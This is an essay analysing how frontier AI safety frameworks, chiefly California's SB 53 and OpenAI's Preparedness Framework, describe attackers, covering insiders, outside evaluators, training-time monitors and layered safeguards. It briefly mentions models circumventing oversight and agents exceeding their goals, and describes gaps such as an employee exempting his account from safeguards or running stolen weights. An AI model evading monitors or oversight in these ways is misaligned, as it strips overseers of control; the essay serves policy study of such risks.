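California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk by the number of casualties or the size of the losses, and by what the model does, such as giving expert-level help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must explain how they set thresholds for such risks, but they could comply without describing a reseller, a teenager or an online collective. The cyberattack example does cover some agents that exceed their goals.

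The weapons tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework refer to novices and experts, as its Preparedness Framework does. Insiders appear only in the section on security, where OpenAI commits to screening staff and monitoring for unusual activity. The risk assessment covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases and only for the risk that they circumvent oversight. An employee who uses an unreleased model to plan an attack may therefore fall outside the assessment, even if the security team is monitoring for insider threats.

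Under its framework, OpenAI uses investigations of serious incidents in its risk analysis, and EU rules can require it to update its published report on a model after an incident. But OpenAI doesn't commit to revising its descriptions of attackers in response.

### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that most of the document dates from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were now reaching the critical levels the company had imagined. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the new version will combine safeguards for training and release. The company also intends to involve outside organisations.

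The new version doesn't seem to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI's *Safety* page listed no new framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. According to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for documenting the safety of training runs. It is unclear whether that work is part of the same rewrite.

We therefore don't know how the new version will describe attackers, but the announcement contains some hints. It names no types of attacker, and the safeguards it describes are mostly meant to contain the models. For example, automated detectors watch a model's internal activity during training and should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The emphasis on containment makes sense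 after the Hugging Face intrusion, but the new framework will fix only one of the omissions if it describes the model as a threat in more detail and leaves "novice" and "expert" as they are.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that developers base shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. This would make attackers even less prominent. Perplexity could help compare the general ability of different companies' models, but it can't show whether a model helps a hospital clerk more than a professional hacker, because the measurement involves no user.

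It is also unclear who would run the tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains. The existing framework gives no details of its capability tests, as ailabwatch pointed out about the 2025 version in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A rewrite could specify participants, budgets and numbers of attempts.

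### The costs of detailed profiles

The trial based on the clerk needs 120 volunteers for two weeks. Twenty such trials would need 2,400 volunteers, and developers would have to repeat them for each major model. It would be cheaper to let agents attempt each task first and recruit volunteers only when the agents come close to the threshold. OpenAI already uses automated tests in a similar way, to rule out a dangerous capability before it considers more expensive evidence, such as testing by human experts. In the automated version of the clerk trial, the agents would need the clerk's login, because otherwise the test would only rule out an attacker without that access.

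Publishing a detailed profile with its success rate shows criminals which approach works, but if a developer keeps its profiles secret, nobody can check whether it changed them after seeing the results. The developer could give a sealed copy of the profiles to an outside body before testing begins and publish only a summary. Reviewers could later compare the summary with the sealed copy.

A developer also can't test some types of attacker on its own. It can buy access through a cloud host and test the filters, but it can't offer the host's technicians money to see whether they would copy the weights. The host would have to agree to that test and choose people to run it. Testing the developer's own executives is even harder, because they could find out about the test, limit it or suppress the result. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its internal safety group's recommendations, although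 a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

These problems are the best argument for outside evaluators. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, organisations that study or evaluate AI models. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect what readers can judge.

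The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This would seriously hinder an investigation of a senior insider, since employees' accounts might be the main evidence. The first assessments focus on the models' behaviour and on safeguards during training and internal use, and don't attempt such an investigation.

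Outside evaluators depend on the developer for access and can make mistakes, as AISI's incident shows. They are still better placed than the developer's employees to test its leaders, as long as those leaders can't end the contract because they dislike the questions.

### Whether broad safeguards make profiles unnecessary

A developer could argue that it doesn't need to know who is attacking if its safeguards work against everyone. A filter that blocks instructions for making a pathogen can protect against a terrorist, a curious student and a thief with someone else's password. The same sandbox can contain an agent whether a criminal directs it or it has gone beyond its goal. These safeguards may also work against attackers nobody has thought of, whereas a list of profiles will always be incomplete. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a layered defence of this kind,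 with sandboxes during research, close monitoring of internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

Layering safeguards can be very effective. If three independent safeguards each stop 90% of attacks, only 0.1% get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). When resources are limited, a developer may reduce risk more by adding another safeguard than by writing another attacker profile when it already has many. Some precautions, such as encrypting the weights or fixing a known jailbreak, are worth taking whoever the attackers are.

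But the 90% is an average over the attackers in the test. If an employee exempts his own account from the first two safeguards, only the third applies, and 10% of his attacks get through, a hundred times the original rate. Someone who runs a stolen copy of the model on his own computers avoids all three. To find these gaps, a developer has to ask who could get around each safeguard, which depends on the attacker's access, tools and number of attempts.

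Profiles can also show where a broad safeguard does more harm than good. The OALABS researchers expected this of broader refusals. A developer could start with safeguards that apply to everyone, then use a few very different profiles to check which attackers those safeguards fail to stop.
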